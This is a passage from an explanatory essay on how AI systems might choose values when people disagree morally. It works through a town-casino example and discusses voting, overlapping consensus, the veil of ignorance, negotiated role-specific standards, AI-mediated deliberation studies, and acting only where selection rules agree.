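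The epistemic method requires someone to supply the −10 and the +4, and to decide how far a neighbour's opinion is evidence about right and wrong, even though it looks more cautious. Unlike Alice and Bob, who agree on what would show that the cinema is open, people who disagree about morality often don't agree on what would show that either of them is right.

The residents might also disagree about which of the three responses to use. Robinson points out that a system could respond to this second disagreement with another vote, or treat it as more evidence, but the system has to start somewhere, however many layers it adds. She suggests starting wherever the moral risk is lowest, considering both the chance of a moral mistake and how bad it would be. This doesn't favour one response in general. A vote that inferred people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases might be riskier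 than consulting moral philosophers, but a vote based on better information might not be.

This is good advice for a designer, who has to choose something, but it still requires a view about what would be a serious moral loss. Robinson also sets aside the question of whose preferences count by assuming, for simplicity, that the system knows whom its decision affects and gives them all equal weight.

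### Principles that opponents can share

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair, an approach between taking a vote and adopting a moral theory. He argues that even if someone discovered the true theory, they couldn't reliably persuade everyone else, and building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it. He considers three ways of finding such principles.

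One approach is to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Human rights may be an example, since one person might support them because life is sacred and another because they promote welfare. Similarly, a review of 84 documents on AI ethics found them converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But it also found that the documents differed substantially about what these words meant and whom they applied to. Ana and Ben could therefore both endorse fairness and still disagree about the casino.

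Another way, also from Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might want to keep opportunities for human control. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off people most.

Behind the veil, Ben would not know that he thinks gambling is wrong, so he might agree to let adults gamble as long as they harm nobody else. Once the veil lifted, he could ask why he should be bound by a choice he made without his convictions. Robinson raises the similar doubt that people can disagree about what anyone would choose behind the veil and about how much that choice matters.

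Gabriel's third approach is for people to endorse principles through voting and public discussion, which could make the principles legitimate as well as justified. He concedes that choosing the voting method, and deciding whether to represent individuals or states, could lead to a regress.

All three start from the premise that people are free and equal, and they try to accommodate the variety of *reasonable* moral views. These commitments are much less than a full moral theory, because they don't say whether gambling is wrong or what makes a life good. But some people can accept them more easily than others. A resident who believes that religious elders should govern the town has to give up more than Ana does, and someone has to decide whether that resident's objection is reasonable.

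Calling a procedure "fair" also involves some moral judgment. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) class the result of a referendum as a target for AI that we can describe without moral terms. They class "whatever values would be selected via a fair procedure" as a normative target, since nobody can identify those values without knowing what is fair.

### Standards for particular jobs

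Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an approach that requires less agreement. They want many AI systems, each following standards that suit its job and that the people it affects have negotiated. They reject the goal of a single system that satisfies humanity's combined preferences. For example, a driverless car should follow the rules of the road, while a personal assistant should respect its user's values, admit when two options are hard to compare, and perhaps refuse to harm other people directly.

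Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as evidence about which standards people would accept. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would favour building it, but under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach, the copyright holders might get a veto.

This makes some of the casino dispute easier to handle. Ana's assistant could book her a table in the next town without taking a position on whether her own town should have a casino. An AI system advising the council could report the burglary figures accurately and describe how each choice would affect each resident, without recommending one. Ana and Ben could probably agree to that standard today, though the council would still have to decide.

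Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that failing to agree often does little harm, because each side can run its own system if that hardly affects anyone else. Where it does affect others, designers could follow standards that people would hypothetically agree to, ideally ones they could justify to every stakeholder on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. But Ben rejects the casino because of what it would do to the town, and Ana rejects a ban because it would limit her freedom. Deciding which rejection is reasonable is very close to deciding the dispute. The approach therefore needs much less than a full moral theory to guide a personal assistant, but not much less to decide on a casino licence.

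A fair negotiation can also produce a bad result. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that the procedure may endorse bad values if the parties hold them. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They argue that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws, and that it should be competent, accurate, honest and law-abiding, adapting to local values only within those limits.

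Kazeev and Phan reply to the charge of cultural bias that each of these requirements can be tested by something other than popularity. Accuracy can be checked against reality, for instance, and competence against results. This is persuasive about Cai's burglaries, which the AI system would report as a mistake. It does not settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben, because Kazeev and Phan let AI adapt to local values on questions where no such test favours either side.

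The four requirements also don't exclude everything that Kazeev and Phan object to. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate, honest and law-abiding system there could tell a parent that hitting harms children, and then help if the parent still wanted to do it. Kazeev and Phan say that AI needn't carry out every lawful request and that separate safety limits should remain, but those limits need a principle about harm. Favoring what people aspire to over what they do is also a rule about which preferences count, much like siding with Ana's plan to go running over her choice to stay at home.

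### Letting people revise their own views

Deliberation might avoid the choice between expressed and corrected preferences. The town would let people talk and then count the preferences they end up with. Cai, for instance, could learn the burglary figures from a neighbour and give a new score.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for such discussions with 5,734 participants in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement and the system revised it. People preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time over statements that human mediators had written from the same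 opinions. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

These effects are modest but real. They show that people can move towards a shared statement, which is easier than deciding what to do, such as whether to grant a casino licence, because a statement can be vague. The mediator also uses an aggregation rule, since it picks the statement people see by a vote among predicted rankings.

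An earlier experiment suggests that the outcome depends on whose opinions are included. When Bakker and colleagues (2022) secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting, those members were more likely to dissent from the result. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues (2025) thought such systems could in principle combine wide participation, serious discussion and political equality, which tend to conflict. They said that much empirical, technical and theoretical work remained.

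Robinson regards deliberation as only a first step. It may produce agreement, or it may leave people better informed but still disagreeing and in need of some other method. Baum doubts that groups reliably reason better than individuals, because groups can suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and because individuals working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy.

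For the people in the room, deliberation seems to assume less than the other approaches do. They have to be willing to listen, but they can raise any objection they like. However, deliberation treats changes that come from discussion as improvements. If Ben's score rises from −2 to 0 after three meetings, someone may have persuaded him, or he may have got tired of being the only objector, and the council will record the same score either way. Another limitation is that future residents can't attend the meetings.

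### Acting only where the rules agree

A more cautious council could try every defensible selection rule and act only if they all agreed. Robinson's account of moral risk gives a reason for this, since an option that every plausible moral theory permits carries very little of it. Here is the test applied to the casino, with and without Ben's moral objection:

| Preferences counted | Total with Ben | Total without Ben |
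|---|---|---|
| As expressed today | +1 | +3 |
| When calm | −3 | −1 |
| Calm, with Cai's false belief corrected | +1 | +3 |
| Ten years on | −5 | −3 |

Four of the eight totals favour opening the casino and four don't, so the test gives no verdict. It does show the council which disagreements matter. Leaving Ben out never changes the decision within a row, so if the residents could agree on a row, they wouldn't have to settle whether moral objections count. (They might have to if they combined the present and later rows, because Ben then affects how much weight on later wishes would keep the casino shut.)

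If the test produces no verdict, the lot stays empty, so that result isn't neutral either. If the casino were already open and the council were deciding whether to close it, the same table would again produce no verdict, and the casino would stay open. The test therefore favours whatever already exists, and someone who dislikes the status quo can ask why it deserves that advantage.

The council also has to say which rules are defensible. If anyone may add a rule, such as counting only landowners, the test will hardly ever recommend anything. If the council allows only the rule in the third row, the test recommends opening the casino. Someone applying the test doesn't have to rank the defensible rules, so they need less than a full moral theory. But the rules on the list determine who counts and which objections are treated as reasonable.

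Sometimes adding an option helps more than improving the rule. Suppose the council offers a five-year licence, and nobody will start to mind the noise before it expires. If nobody later minds that the casino once existed, the total ten years on becomes zero and the other rows stay the same. Only the row in which people are calm but Cai is still mistaken then counts against opening. If the residents agree that Cai's mistake should be corrected, every remaining total is zero or higher, with or without Ben. They need to agree only on that mild premise, and can leave open how much the future matters and whether Ben's conviction belongs in the sum.

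This depends on the numbers. If Ben's score were −5, the corrected total would be 2 − 5 + 1 = −2, and the residents would again be arguing about whether to count him.

### How much has to be decided in advance?

Every one of these methods has needed a moral judgement at the start, so a sceptic could say the town might as well argue about gambling directly. The best reply is that arguing directly needs starting judgements too. Anyone who applies a moral theory has to choose it first, and the people who reject it will want to know why it should govern them. If every method needs starting judgements, it is more useful to ask how little people must accept at the beginning and who can challenge it later.

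The methods differ a great deal by that standard. Nearly everyone in the town could accept the premise "Tell Cai the burglary figures before asking again", but Ben would immediately reject "Count only what people want for their own lives". Baum and Slavkovik conclude that without moral consensus, the best available method is to state the assumptions, let people examine them and remain open to revision. The council could publish its selection rule, hear objections and set a date for reconsidering both the rule and the licence. If Ben lost, he would at least know which assumption had led to the result and where to contest it. Users of a chatbot trained on the pooled choices of hired annotators usually can't find out that much.

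This reply is limited because the question of standing returns when we ask who may challenge the rule. Children may not be allowed to, and future residents can't. Even a premise as short as "everyone affected counts equally" could commit the town to counting animals and thousands of people not yet born. Baum notes that designers who start from a moral theory face such questions too, and that their answers may matter more than whether they consult society.

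Ana and Ben may not need to go that far. They could agree that the residents should decide, that everyone should hear the facts first, and that any licence should expire in five years unless the town renews it. These are moral premises, and a neighbour who thinks no vote can authorise gambling will reject the first. But Ana and Ben can accept all three and still disagree about whether gambling is wrong.
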